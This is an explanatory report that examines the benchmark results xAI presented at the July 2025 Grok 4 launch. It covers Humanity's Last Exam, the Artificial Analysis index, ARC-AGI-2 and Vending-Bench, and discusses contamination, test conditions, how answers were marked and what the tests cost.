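# The benchmark claims at xAI's Grok 4 launch, July 2025

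## What xAI claimed on the night of the launch

Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4, a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots), on the night of 9 July 2025, Pacific time. In a livestream on X, the social network Musk owns, he and his staff presented it as "the smartest AI in the world" and supported the claim mainly with results from four tests. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions by subject experts, and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several published tests, both use exam-style questions. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of abstract visual puzzles, and Vending-Bench is a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine business.

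AI researchers call such tests benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so different models' scores on the same tasks can be compared. How much a score shows about a model depends on details that rarely fit on a slide, such as which version of the model took the test, what help it had, and whether its developer could have seen the tasks beforehand.

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, and xAI became SpaceXAI that July, according to Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). *Grok 4*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis' page on the model, lists it as deprecated and points readers to a later Grok.

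### The livestream

The stream was scheduled for 8 p.m. Pacific time. It began more than an hour late and had more than 1.5 million viewers at one point, Field reported in The Verge's *Musk makes grand promises about Grok 4*. A day earlier, Grok had posted antisemitic remarks on X, including praise of Adolf Hitler. CBS News' *Musk unveils Grok 4 update* attributed the remarks to the previous model, Grok 3. Nobody on the stream mentioned the episode, as Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* noted. Earlier that day, though, Musk had written that Grok was "too eager to please" and that xAI was fixing it.

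Musk made stronger claims as he spoke. He first said that Grok 4 would get perfect scores every time on the SAT, the American college admission test, and near-perfect scores on the GRE, its counterpart for graduate school, even on questions it had never seen. According to Axios, he then said Grok 4 was "smarter than almost all graduate students in all disciplines simultaneously". A few minutes later he called it "post-graduate, Ph.D. level in everything", and a minute after that he said it was better than PhD level.

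Musk limited the last of these claims, saying that "with respect to academic questions" Grok 4 was "better than PhD level in every subject, no exceptions". He added that at times "it may lack common sense", and that it had not yet invented new technologies or discovered new physics, which he called a matter of time. PinkNews' *Elon Musk unveils Grok 4 in the wake of Nazi controversy* (2025) printed the passage in full. In a machine-made transcript of the stream, hosted by the podcast app Metacast as *Elon Musk's Gives AI Updates!!!* (2025), Musk states the restriction to academic questions twice and says he wants to emphasise it.

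Exam scores are the right sort of support for a claim limited to academic questions. They are much weaker support for Musk's unqualified claim of "the smartest AI in the world", or for the opening line of xAI's written announcement, *Grok 4* (2025), which calls Grok 4 "the most intelligent model in the world".

Even within exams, much of the claim concerns breadth. Musk guessed on stream that a human could score perhaps 5% at best on Humanity's Last Exam, because someone brilliant in linguistics or chemistry will not be at postgraduate level in everything else. That is probably fair, but a model can beat every individual on such an exam and still lose to the specialist in each subject. KOAA's *Musk unveils Grok 4 AI update after chatbot posted antisemitic remarks* (2025) quotes a stronger claim from Musk, that Grok 4 "essentially never gets math/physics exam questions wrong" unless they are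 "skillfully adversarial". xAI's own results on Humanity's Last Exam, which includes both subjects, fit poorly with that claim, since even Grok 4's strongest version missed more than half of the full set.

Musk and his staff also admitted that Grok 4 handled images badly. Engadget's *Elon Musk spent almost an hour talking about Grok* quoted Musk describing it as "partially blind". He said xAI was already training a new underlying model to correct this.

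xAI gave live demonstrations between the slides. One employee gave Grok 4 a mathematics problem from Humanity's Last Exam, said he did not fully understand the mathematics, and reported that the model's answer matched the one he had looked up in advance. Another showed Grok's animation of two black holes colliding and pointed out that it used approximations that break down near the centre. The stronger version of the model spent about four and a half minutes browsing betting sites and other pages, then gave the Los Angeles Dodgers a 21.6% chance of winning baseball's World Series. A single problem chosen by a presenter who already has the answer doesn't show how often the model is right, so the audience had to rely on the benchmarks for that.

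### How xAI said it had trained the model

xAI attributed the scores mainly to a change in where it spent its computing power. Developers first put a language model through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. Grok 3 owed its gains over Grok 2 largely to more pretraining. For Grok 4, xAI put the extra computation into reinforcement learning.

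In reinforcement learning, the model is trained on problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics. It writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a checker compares the answer with the correct one. If they match, the training procedure makes similar reasoning more likely, and if they don't, less likely. After training on a great many problems, the model works through a question at length, and often corrects its own mistakes, before it answers.

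xAI said it ran this reinforcement learning stage "at pretraining scale" on Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation). This was striking because developers had until recently treated reinforcement learning as a comparatively small step after pretraining. xAI also reported a sixfold gain in training efficiency and a large effort to collect problems with checkable answers in many fields beyond mathematics and programming. It said the whole run used "over an order of magnitude more compute" than before, meaning more than ten times as much. On the livestream, Musk said that each generation had received ten times as much training as the last, so Grok 4 had received a hundred times as much as Grok 2.

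Outsiders had no way to check this account. The announcement doesn't give the total computation or list the training data. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk introduced Grok 4 last night* noted that xAI had published no model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model and how they tested it. The account is still plausible in outline. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, described the same shift from pretraining in Grok 3 to reasoning in Grok 4.

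Reinforcement learning needs tasks with answers that a checker can mark, and exam benchmarks consist of such tasks. A model trained this way has therefore practised extensively on something close to the test format, even if it has never seen a test question. One presenter described the supply of suitable problems as a bottleneck, because they must be hard and come with a reliable signal of right and wrong, and fewer of them remain hard as the model improves. The same presenter said that Grok's score on Humanity's Last Exam without outside help had climbed from single digits to about a quarter of the questions during training, and xAI's announcement includes a chart of that progress.

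xAI also trained Grok 4 to use tools. In this context a tool is software that the model may call on while it answers, here mainly a Python interpreter, which runs short programs, and web search. Grok 3 could use tools too, but xAI had not specifically trained it to do so, and the presenters called the results weaker and less reliable. With a Python interpreter the model can calculate where it would otherwise have to estimate, and with web search it can look up facts missing from its training. Scores with and without tools are therefore scores for different abilities.

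### One model and a team of copies

xAI launched two versions. Grok 4 is a single agent: one run of the model works on a question and answers it. Grok 4 Heavy starts several such agents on the same question in parallel. Each works independently, the agents then exchange their results, and the system produces one final answer. Musk compared this to a study group and said that it was more than a majority vote, because often only one agent finds the trick that solves a problem and the others can adopt it once they have seen it.

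Heavy relies on test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering rather than during training. A developer can increase it by letting one agent reason for longer or by running more agents in parallel. Musk said Heavy uses roughly ten times as much as Grok 4. The extra computation improves answers but costs more, and the subscription prices reflected this. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'* reported prices of $30 a month for Grok 4 and $300 a month for the tier that included Heavy.

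Grok 4 and Heavy also differed in access. Other companies and researchers could send questions to Grok 4 automatically through its API (application programming interface), which is how outside testers usually run a benchmark. VentureBeat reported that Heavy was on the API too, but xAI's announcement offers only Grok 4 there and presents Heavy as part of the $300 subscription.

After the stream, the programmer Simon Willison looked for a written version of the results but found none. He wrote in his post *Grok 4* that he was unsure whether the scores belonged to Grok 4 or to Heavy.

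### Where the four scores came from

Readers of these scores need to know whether the model could have seen the questions before, as well as which version was tested and which tools it used. Contamination occurs when test questions or answers reach a model, either through its training text or through a web search during the test. A contaminated score can reflect memory rather than reasoning. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the wider problem of overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and then does badly on new ones. The paper also reports a common complaint that AI companies have a reason to "train to the test" because they want high scores for marketing.

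The usual defence is a hidden test set, whose tasks the benchmark's owner does not publish. This works less well for commercial models, because they run on their developers' servers and the owner has to send the tasks there. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind ARC-AGI-2, therefore keeps two unpublished sets of 120 tasks each. It tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set, accepting some risk of leakage, and reserves a fully private set for its own competition.

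Three of the four results appeared on the livestream. Humanity's Last Exam came first and took up the most time, followed by older mathematics, science and programming tests. Later a presenter turned to ARC-AGI-2, thanked an ARC Prize representative in the audience, and said the organisation had checked Grok 4's performance within the previous twelve hours. He gave the score as 15.8%, while ARC Prize published 15.9%. ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, told Scientific American that the foundation had tested the model on data xAI had no access to, and had approved the slide.

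Two members of Andon Labs, the company that built Vending-Bench, then appeared in person. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes the test as measuring "long-term coherence and business management performance". Its result is a sum of money, and Musk worked out on the spot that a million such vending machines would bring in $4.7 billion a year.

Artificial Analysis published its index result for Grok 4 on X and declared it "now the leading AI model". The Decoder's *Musk unveils Grok 4 as xAI's new AI model* (2025) reproduced the post. The index did not come up on the stream.

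| Test | Headline score | Version tested | Who ran it | Were the tasks hidden? | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 44.4% with tools (50.7% on the text-only questions) | Grok 4 Heavy | xAI | No | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google), 26.9% with tools |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 73 | Grok 4 | Artificial Analysis | No, the index combines published tests | o3 (OpenAI) and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70 each |
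| ARC-AGI-2 | 15.9% | Grok 4 | ARC Prize | Yes, semi-private set | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic), 8.6% |
| Vending-Bench | $4,694 net worth, average of five runs | Grok 4 | Andon Labs | Simulation, no list of questions | Claude Opus 4, $2,077 |

Outsiders measured three of these four results, which is more independent testing than company launches often include. But xAI had given all three testers access before the release. It knew Grok 4's results on ARC-AGI-2 and Vending-Bench when it decided to present them, and it could have left out a disappointing score without anyone noticing. Because xAI chose which tests to show, viewers could not infer from these results how Grok 4 would do on tests xAI had passed over, though this does not make the measurements wrong.

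At the launch, xAI spent the most time on its Humanity's Last Exam result, which had the least outside checking. xAI ran the test itself, and the exam's public leaderboard did not yet include the scores when Scientific American reported on the launch. The margin in the table is also between a team of agents, Grok 4 Heavy, and a rival's single model. Anyone paying $300 a month could type questions into Heavy one at a time, but it had no API that would let an outside tester run all 2,500.

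## Exam questions: Humanity's Last Exam and the Artificial Analysis index

The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, built Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) because older exams no longer distinguished strong models from one another. Leading models had passed 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general academic knowledge. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, got the idea for a harder exam from a conversation with Musk, who thought tests like MMLU were too easy, according to a mirrored copy of the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*.

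### How the exam was built and marked

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) is a set of questions from nearly 1,000 contributors at more than 500 institutions in 50 countries. Most contributors were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees, and the organisers offered them co-authorship and a share of $500,000 in prizes. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird supports. Another gives a verse of the Psalms in Hebrew and asks which syllables end in a consonant sound, according to recent research on medieval pronunciation. About three quarters of the questions need a short exact answer, and the rest are multiple choice with at least five options. Around 14% include an image.

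The organisers wanted questions that models could not yet answer, so they first tried each submission on several leading models and rejected it if the models got it right. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed to answer correctly. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped improve and select them. The organisers published 2,500 and kept another set private to check later whether a model had merely learned the public ones.

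This filter partly explains the very low early scores, such as 2.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 3.0% for Grok 2. But a question whose official answer is wrong will also usually pass the filter, because a model's correct answer won't match the official one. The organisers relied on two rounds of human review and a public review after release to catch such mistakes.

Each model gives an explanation, an answer and a percentage for its confidence. A second model, OpenAI's o3-mini in the organisers' own tests, compares the answer with the official one and accepts equivalent forms, such as a decimal in place of a fraction. A model gets no credit for saying it doesn't know, as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* points out. The organisers separately report how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and most models have been badly overconfident. xAI's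 announcement gives only accuracy.

Phan and colleagues wrote that a high score on Humanity's Last Exam would show expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but would not by itself suggest that a model could do research independently.

### Four different Grok 4 scores

People quoted four HLE scores for Grok 4 after the launch, often without the conditions attached to them. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the single-model results for Grok 4 and its two closest rivals with and without tools. Heavy's result on the full exam belongs in a row of its own:

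| Setting | xAI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no tools | 25.4% (Grok 4) | 21.6% | 21% |
| One model with tools | 38.6% (Grok 4) | 26.9% | 24.9% |
| Several agents with tools | 44.4% (Grok 4 Heavy) | – | – |

Heavy's headline 17.5-percentage-point lead over Gemini comes partly from comparing a team of agents with a single model. The ordinary Grok 4 leads Gemini by 11.7 points. Google had a more powerful system, Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think, but had not yet released it to the public.

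Tools account for most of the remaining gap, adding 13.2 points to Grok 4's score and only 5.3 to Gemini's. xAI deserves some credit for this, since it had trained Grok 4 to use tools and its customers benefit from that. But xAI described the set-up only as "Python and Internet tools", so a reader can't tell whether the rivals had equally good search or as much time to use it.

The closest comparison of the models themselves is therefore Grok 4's 25.4% against Gemini's 21.6%, with each model working alone and without tools. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the exam makers' paper published in *Nature*, also gives Gemini 21.6%, with a margin of error of 1.6 points. Grok 4's margin should be about the same size, so its lead of 3.8 points is probably real. The lead lasted about a month, until OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored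 25.3% according to the *Nature* paper.

Artificial Analysis also ran the exam on Grok 4 and got 23.9%, according to Design for Online's *xAI*, a page that collects the firm's results. Artificial Analysis used no tools, left out the image questions and took the original questions from January 2025, whereas xAI used the version of 3 April. Given those differences, 23.9% is good independent support for xAI's 25.4%, but it is not evidence for or against the higher scores with tools.

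The fourth score, 50.7%, was Heavy's result on the questions without images. *ReThinker* (2026) puts their number at 2,158, which leaves 342 with images. If both of Heavy's scores came from the same run, it answered about 1,110 questions correctly on the full exam, about 1,094 of them text-only. The other 16 or so correct answers are about 5% of the image questions, roughly what a model would get by guessing on the multiple-choice ones. The estimate is rough, but it fits Musk's admission that Grok 4 was "partially blind". Heavy passed 50% only with the image questions left out, which xAI did not mention when it once called Heavy the first model to score 50% on the exam.

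Others mixed up the conditions too. The DeepLearning.AI article mislabels Heavy's 44.4% as a score without tools, and *ReThinker* gives 25.4% as a text-only result, although Scientific American had reported it for the whole exam. The software company Zoom later started the *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, partly because so many people were comparing full-exam scores with text-only ones.

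### The missing leaderboard entry and the open web

Scientific American could not establish why Grok 4 was missing from the exam's leaderboard. xAI might not have submitted its results, or the organisers might still have been reviewing them. Users of Manifold, a prediction market that runs on play money, gave Grok 4 a 1% chance of appearing on the leaderboard within a month with a score of 45% or more. A trader who believed xAI's announcement could have made the same bet, because xAI had claimed only 44.4%. The official leaderboard also concentrates on models without tools, as Zoom notes, so xAI's best scores, which used tools, were a poor fit for it.

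Web search raises a more serious doubt about those scores. The organisers asked for questions that nobody could answer with a quick search, but they then published the questions and answers, so a model searching for an obscure fact might find the exam question with its answer.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three degrees of this problem. In the mildest, the search results contain URLs that name the benchmark or a question in it. In the next, the model finds the article or passage the question is based on, which greatly narrows the search, and in the worst, it finds the answer.

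xAI's announcement mentions no blocked websites and no check for leaked answers. There is some evidence that Heavy was prone to this kind of contamination. The research group Epoch AI, which tested Grok 4 on mathematics, found that Heavy searched the web so readily that it often turned up published solutions to problems the tester wanted it to solve unaided. How many HLE questions Heavy answered in this way is unknown. It could be very few, but until someone measures it, 38.6%, 44.4% and 50.7% are scores for reasoning and searching together, and some of the searching may have been for the answers.

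Grok 4 had no web access when it scored 25.4%, so it couldn't have looked up answers during the test. Its training data could still have included the questions, which had been public for more than five months. The *Nature* paper lists models released after the exam separately for this reason. Scores on the private questions would be the natural check, but xAI's published scores are for the public ones.

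### HLE scores since then

Grok 4's scores with tools were far above those reported for the exam in June 2025, which were all below 30%. Phan and colleagues had thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025, and models came close. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* put the record in February 2026 at 48.4%, by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, compared with about 90% for human experts in their own subjects.

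By October 2026 the best models scored well above Heavy. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* shows Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 61.4% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 59.1%. In August 2026 the firm changed the model that marks the answers, so these figures aren't perfectly comparable with the 23.9% it gave Grok 4, but that change is unlikely to explain much of a gap that size.

Later that month the firm replaced the exam with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from the same organisers, half testing reasoning and half knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 68% for Claude Opus 5.5, with 78% on reasoning and 58% on knowledge. So the leading models now do worse on recalling obscure facts than on reasoning.

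### The mathematics charts

xAI also showed results from three American school mathematics competitions. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) ask for short answers, which a program can check. The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) asks for full proofs, which experts have to mark.

xAI paid Epoch AI to assess Grok 4's mathematics and left it full editorial control. In Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*, the reviewer called some of xAI's charts misleading, though not in a way that undermined the overall conclusion about the model. A client had paid for the report, which is a reason for caution about its praise, but much less so about its criticism.

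Epoch's first objection concerned Python. xAI reported AIME and HMMT scores both with and without a Python interpreter, but the organisers write the problems for students to solve by hand. One AIME problem from 2025 asks how many ordered triples of whole numbers from 1 to 729 have cubes that add up to a multiple of 2,187. There are about 387 million triples, and a short program can count the right ones without any mathematical insight. A student needs an argument about remainders and a long series of cases. Epoch put the problem to Grok 4 through the API 100 times and got two correct answers.

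This objection doesn't apply to the scores without Python. MathArena, an independent project that tests models on recent competitions, tested Grok 4 on AIME and HMMT, and Epoch AI found its results statistically indistinguishable from xAI's. Epoch also combined the two competitions with a practice version of AIME, for 105 problems in total. Grok 4 scored 88%, ahead of the previous best of 85%, which Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini shared. Epoch called this a small step forward, which seems right because the lead is about three problems.

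The USAMO score is harder to assess because xAI's own staff marked the proofs. They gave Heavy 61.9%, or 26 out of 42 points, on six problems worth seven points each. xAI told Epoch that Heavy reliably solved the two easiest problems and one of medium difficulty, worth 21 points in total, and sometimes earned five or six points on each of the two hardest. About five of the 26 points therefore depended on how generously xAI marked incomplete proofs.

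Epoch AI read Heavy's best attempts at those two problems. One is about a game in which a player marks infinitely many cities on a plane, and Heavy's proof contained a step that holds only for a finite number. The other asks for a proof that a group of people can share cupcakes fairly. Heavy misapplied a theorem and proved only that they could do so by cutting the cupcakes, which the problem does not allow. Epoch's reviewer would have given this second attempt a lower mark. With no credit for the two hardest problems, Heavy's score would have been 50%.

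Even 50% would have been a strong result. Publicly available models had until then solved only the two easy problems, and Google's unreleased Deep Think was the only other system known to have solved the medium one. Epoch AI also noted that no company then met its standard for marking proofs, which requires outside graders who use a common marking scheme and don't know which model wrote each solution. MathArena marks proofs this way, but it could not test Heavy, which had no API.

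### How the Intelligence Index reached 73

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index avoids several of these problems. The firm runs every test itself, gives all models the same prompts and counts only the first answer to each question. It tested the ordinary Grok 4, with early access from xAI, on a set of tests unchanged since February 2025. xAI could not have picked the tests to suit its model, though it had five months to see which ones they were.

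Grok 4 scored 73 on the Artificial Analysis index, and o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored 70. The index is a weighted average, but Artificial Analysis doesn't give the weights for that version in its public history. Grok 4's individual scores, as Design for Online lists them, are consistent with giving half the weight to knowledge and reasoning, a quarter to mathematics and a quarter to programming, divided equally within each group.

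| Test | Subject | Grok 4's score | Assumed weight | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | General academic knowledge | 86.6 | 1/6 | 14.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 87.7 | 1/6 | 14.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions, many fields | 23.9 | 1/6 | 4.0 |
| MATH-500 | School competition mathematics | 99.0 | 1/8 | 12.4 |
| AIME 2024 | Harder competition mathematics | 94.3 | 1/8 | 11.8 |
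| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming | 81.9 | 1/8 | 10.2 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 45.7 | 1/8 | 5.7 |
| **Total** | | | | **73.1** |

A plain average of the seven scores would be 74.2, which rounds to 74, so the weighted scheme is probably the right one.

xAI's 3.8-point lead over Gemini on HLE would add only 0.6 of a point on the index, so most of Grok 4's three-point lead there must have come from other tests. Grok 4 was already close to full marks on the two mathematics tests, and perfect marks on both would have added less than one point to its total. On GPQA Diamond, it scored 87.7%, well above the 65% that Artificial Analysis gives for people with doctorates. This is probably the best support in the index for Musk's "PhD level" claim, but the test's questions are all in science, and Musk had said "every subject".

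All seven tests used published questions, and Artificial Analysis soon began to replace them. It dropped MATH-500 and AIME 2024 on 5 August 2025, less than four weeks after the launch. In 2026 it dropped MMLU-Pro and LiveCodeBench in January, GPQA Diamond in September, and the last of the seven, SciCode and the original version of HLE, in October. According to Artificial Analysis, 60% of the current index is based on private questions or withheld answers, which makes it much harder to prepare for.

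Scores from different versions of the index are not comparable. Design for Online, which assessed Grok 4 in May 2026, lists its score as 41.5. By August, Artificial Analysis' page on the model gave it 22, below the median of 28 for comparable models. The score fell because the tests had become harder. Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) reports that Grok 4's successor scored 54 and came fourth in July 2026. That would look like a steep decline from Grok 4's 73 to anyone who didn't know the tests had changed.

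### What the answers cost

The index score does not include price. xAI charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Grok 4. The output price matters more for a reasoning model because customers also pay for the reasoning it writes before it answers. At the time, a million output tokens cost $8 for o3, $10 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and $75 for Claude Opus 4. Grok 4 was therefore more expensive than its two closest rivals on the index and far cheaper than Anthropic's largest model.

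The bill also depends on how many tokens a model uses. In the *Nature* paper's tests, accuracy on HLE rose with longer reasoning up to about 16,400 output tokens per question and then fell. At that length, the 2,500 questions would take about 41 million output tokens. Excluding input, those would cost about $614 with Grok 4, $410 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, $328 with o3 and $3,070 with Claude Opus 4. Artificial Analysis said Grok 4 used slightly more tokens than its peers, so the real cost gap between Grok 4 and the two cheaper models was probably somewhat wider.

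Heavy had no price per token, but Musk estimated that it used ten times as much computation, which would bring the cost of the same exam to around $6,100. In xAI's tests with tools, the extra agents raised the score by 5.8 points, or about 145 more correct answers.

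## Puzzles and a simulated shop: ARC-AGI-2 and Vending-Bench

ARC-AGI-2 and Vending-Bench are harder to prepare for than an exam of published questions, and outsiders measured Grok 4's score on both. Grok 4's relative lead over its nearest rival was also larger on these two tests than on the exams.

### How an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle works

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first ARC puzzles in 2019 to measure how well a system learns something new, rather than how much it already knows. Every puzzle has its own rule. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each square has one of ten colours. Chollet and colleagues allow two attempts at each answer.

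In a simple made-up example, the first grid in each pair contains several grey shapes, some with one hole and some with two. In the second grid, the shapes with one hole are blue and those with two are red. The test grid contains new grey shapes, and the solver has to colour them by the same rule. Real ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are usually more complicated, for instance because one rule changes how another applies.

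The puzzles need no specialist knowledge. ARC Prize tested them on members of the public and kept only those that at least two people solved. The average test-taker scored 60%, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. In June 2025, a month before Grok 4's release, ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best* reported "common and complete failure on ARC-AGI-2" among AI models from every major lab.

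ARC Prize sends models the grids as lists of numbers, with one number for each colour, so Grok 4's trouble with images probably had little effect on its score.

### How ARC Prize checked the score

ARC-AGI-2 has 360 evaluation puzzles across its public, semi-private and private sets, 120 of them public, according to Future Timeline (2025). xAI approached ARC Prize with its own result, presumably from the public puzzles. ARC Prize then tested Grok 4 on the semi-private set, got 15.9%, and told Scientific American that this confirmed xAI's result.

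This was a better check against memorisation than any of Grok 4's exam scores had. ARC Prize matched the public and semi-private puzzles closely for difficulty, so if Grok 4 had just memorised the public ones, it would have done much worse on the semi-private ones. When outside teams submit systems, ARC Prize expects the two scores to be within three percentage points.

ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* also rules out web search and, by default, Python, so Grok 4 could not have looked up the answers, though it might have done so on Humanity's Last Exam.

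Some risk of leakage remains, although ARC Prize requires developers to agree not to keep the puzzles. ARC Prize had tested an earlier xAI model, Grok 3 mini, so xAI's servers had probably received the semi-private puzzles before. There is no evidence that xAI kept them.

Some outlets printed 16.2% instead of 15.9%. Neither xAI nor ARC Prize seems to have explained the higher figure, but the difference is less than half a puzzle. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* correctly gives 15.9% but wrongly credits it to xAI's own tests.

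### A lead of nine puzzles

Grok 4's 15.9% is about 19 correct answers on 120 puzzles, and Claude Opus 4's 8.6% is about 10. *Grok 4 Various Things* quotes a post in which xAI called its score "nearly double that of the next best model" and said it established Grok 4 as "the most intelligent AI to date".

Nine puzzles are not many to base that claim on. The standard error of a score measures how much it would vary with a different selection of similar puzzles. For a score *p* on *n* puzzles, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). This is √(0.159 × 0.841/120), or 3.3 percentage points, for Grok 4 and 2.6 points for Opus 4.

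If the two errors are independent, the gap of 7.3 points has a standard error of 4.2 points. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in twelve. The real comparison is probably somewhat more reliable, since both models attempted the same puzzles. But ARC Prize's policy is to run each test only once, so an unusually good or bad run would not average out. Grok 4 was probably better than Opus 4 at these puzzles, but it may have been much less than twice as good.

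ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, was more careful than xAI. He wrote on X that scores under 10% are noisy and that Grok 4, which had passed that level, was showing "non-zero levels of fluid intelligence". Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems rather than recall what one has learned. The result supports his modest claim well, because a solver has to get every square of the answer right, so guessing would score almost nothing. But a person scoring the human average of 60% would solve about 72 of the 120 puzzles, nearly four times as many as Grok 4.

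A system can also score well on ARC-AGI-2 without being broadly intelligent. Chollet and colleagues report a score of 8% for the Tiny Recursive Model, which has only 7 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than a large language model. It can't hold a conversation, yet it nearly matched Opus 4. The winner of ARC Prize's 2025 competition scored 24% on the private puzzles at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle. Researchers designed or tuned these systems for such puzzles, so 15.9% from a general-purpose model is more impressive than the same score from one of them.

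### Cost and later scores

Grok 4 cost $2 to $4 per puzzle, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*. At xAI's price of $15 per million output tokens, that would pay for roughly 130,000 to 270,000 tokens per puzzle. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 9.9%, so Grok 4 kept its lead on ARC-AGI-2 after losing it on Humanity's Last Exam. But GPT-5 was much cheaper, both per puzzle, at $0.73, and per correct answer.

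Grok 4 had lost the lead by December, when ARC Prize (2025) named Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 the best commercial model it had verified. Costs then fell. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026) reports that the Chinese lab DeepSeek's model scored 61.4% at four cents per puzzle, at most a fiftieth of Grok 4's cost. xAI's scores also improved, and ARC Prize's *Grok 4.6* (2026) lists that model at 67.1%.

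| Model | Date | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 15.9% | $2–4 | $13–25 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 9.9% | $0.73 | $7.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37.6% | $2.20 | $5.85 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | July 2026 | 61.4% | $0.04 | $0.07 |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 67.1% | $0.76 | $1.13 |

The newest leader is OpenAI's GPT-6.2, which ARC Prize's *Results* lists at 95.8% in November 2026. Grok 4.6 still has xAI's best score, since Grok 4.7 scored only 61.4% in September.

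Software built around a model can raise its score. The company Poetiq increased the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 31% to 54% with a system that generates, checks and revises possible solutions. The cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31.

ARC Prize has since introduced ARC-AGI-3, in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. Test conditions also make a large difference on this benchmark. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a minimal interface and 99.9% with one that preserves its earlier reasoning. Grok 4.7 scored about 10%.

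### Practising for puzzles nobody has seen

Part of the rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores may come from training on similar puzzles. A developer can train a model on thousands of them even when the test puzzles are hidden. ARC puzzles suit reinforcement learning particularly well because a program can check each answer.

Chollet and colleagues believe that models now overfit to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in this way, "accidentally or intentionally". They found a clue when they tested Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize had sent it only grids of numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours, but the model wrote "Target is Green (3)" in its reasoning. ARC's colour scheme uses green for 3, which Gemini had almost certainly learned from ARC material in its training data.

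Chollet and colleagues could not tell how much such familiarity raises scores. Knowing the colours does not by itself solve any puzzles, but a model that has seen enough ARC material to learn them has probably also seen many of the common rules. Some people suspected that xAI had trained Grok 4 with ARC in mind, but the colour evidence concerns only Gemini.

### ARC Prize's donors

ARC Prize (2025) tightened its procedures on 4 November, four months after the Grok 4 launch. Under its ARC Prize Verified programme, it now certifies scores it has measured on hidden puzzles, and developers may display a badge next to these scores. It also recruited four academics to oversee its methods. The current policy lists three, who review the general approach but not each result.

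In the same announcement, ARC Prize welcomed donations from five AI labs, its first from any lab, to help pay for ARC-AGI-3. xAI was probably one of them, because ARC Prize's homepage listed it as a supporter late that year. AI Engineer's *ARC Prize Foundation* puts xAI's contribution at $1 million as of August 2026. Ndea, the AI lab of ARC Prize's founders Chollet and Mike Knoop, had given $2 million.

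ARC Prize promises in its policy that sponsors get no early look at hidden puzzles and no special influence over its benchmarks. Yet its donor page, *Contribute to Open AI Progress*, which lists $100,000 from Google, offers some donors a place in advisory groups "contributing to next-gen benchmark criteria". That offer is hard to reconcile with the policy, and an organisation that ranks its donors' products would do better not to make it.

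These donations are not a good reason to doubt Grok 4's 15.9%, because ARC Prize published that score months before it announced any money from AI labs. The later results don't suggest favouritism either, since xAI's best model scored almost 29 points below OpenAI's.

### Running a simulated vending machine

Vending-Bench tests whether a model can run a simple business over a long period. No single step is difficult, but the model has to keep track of its orders and stock levels and stick to a sensible plan through hundreds of decisions.

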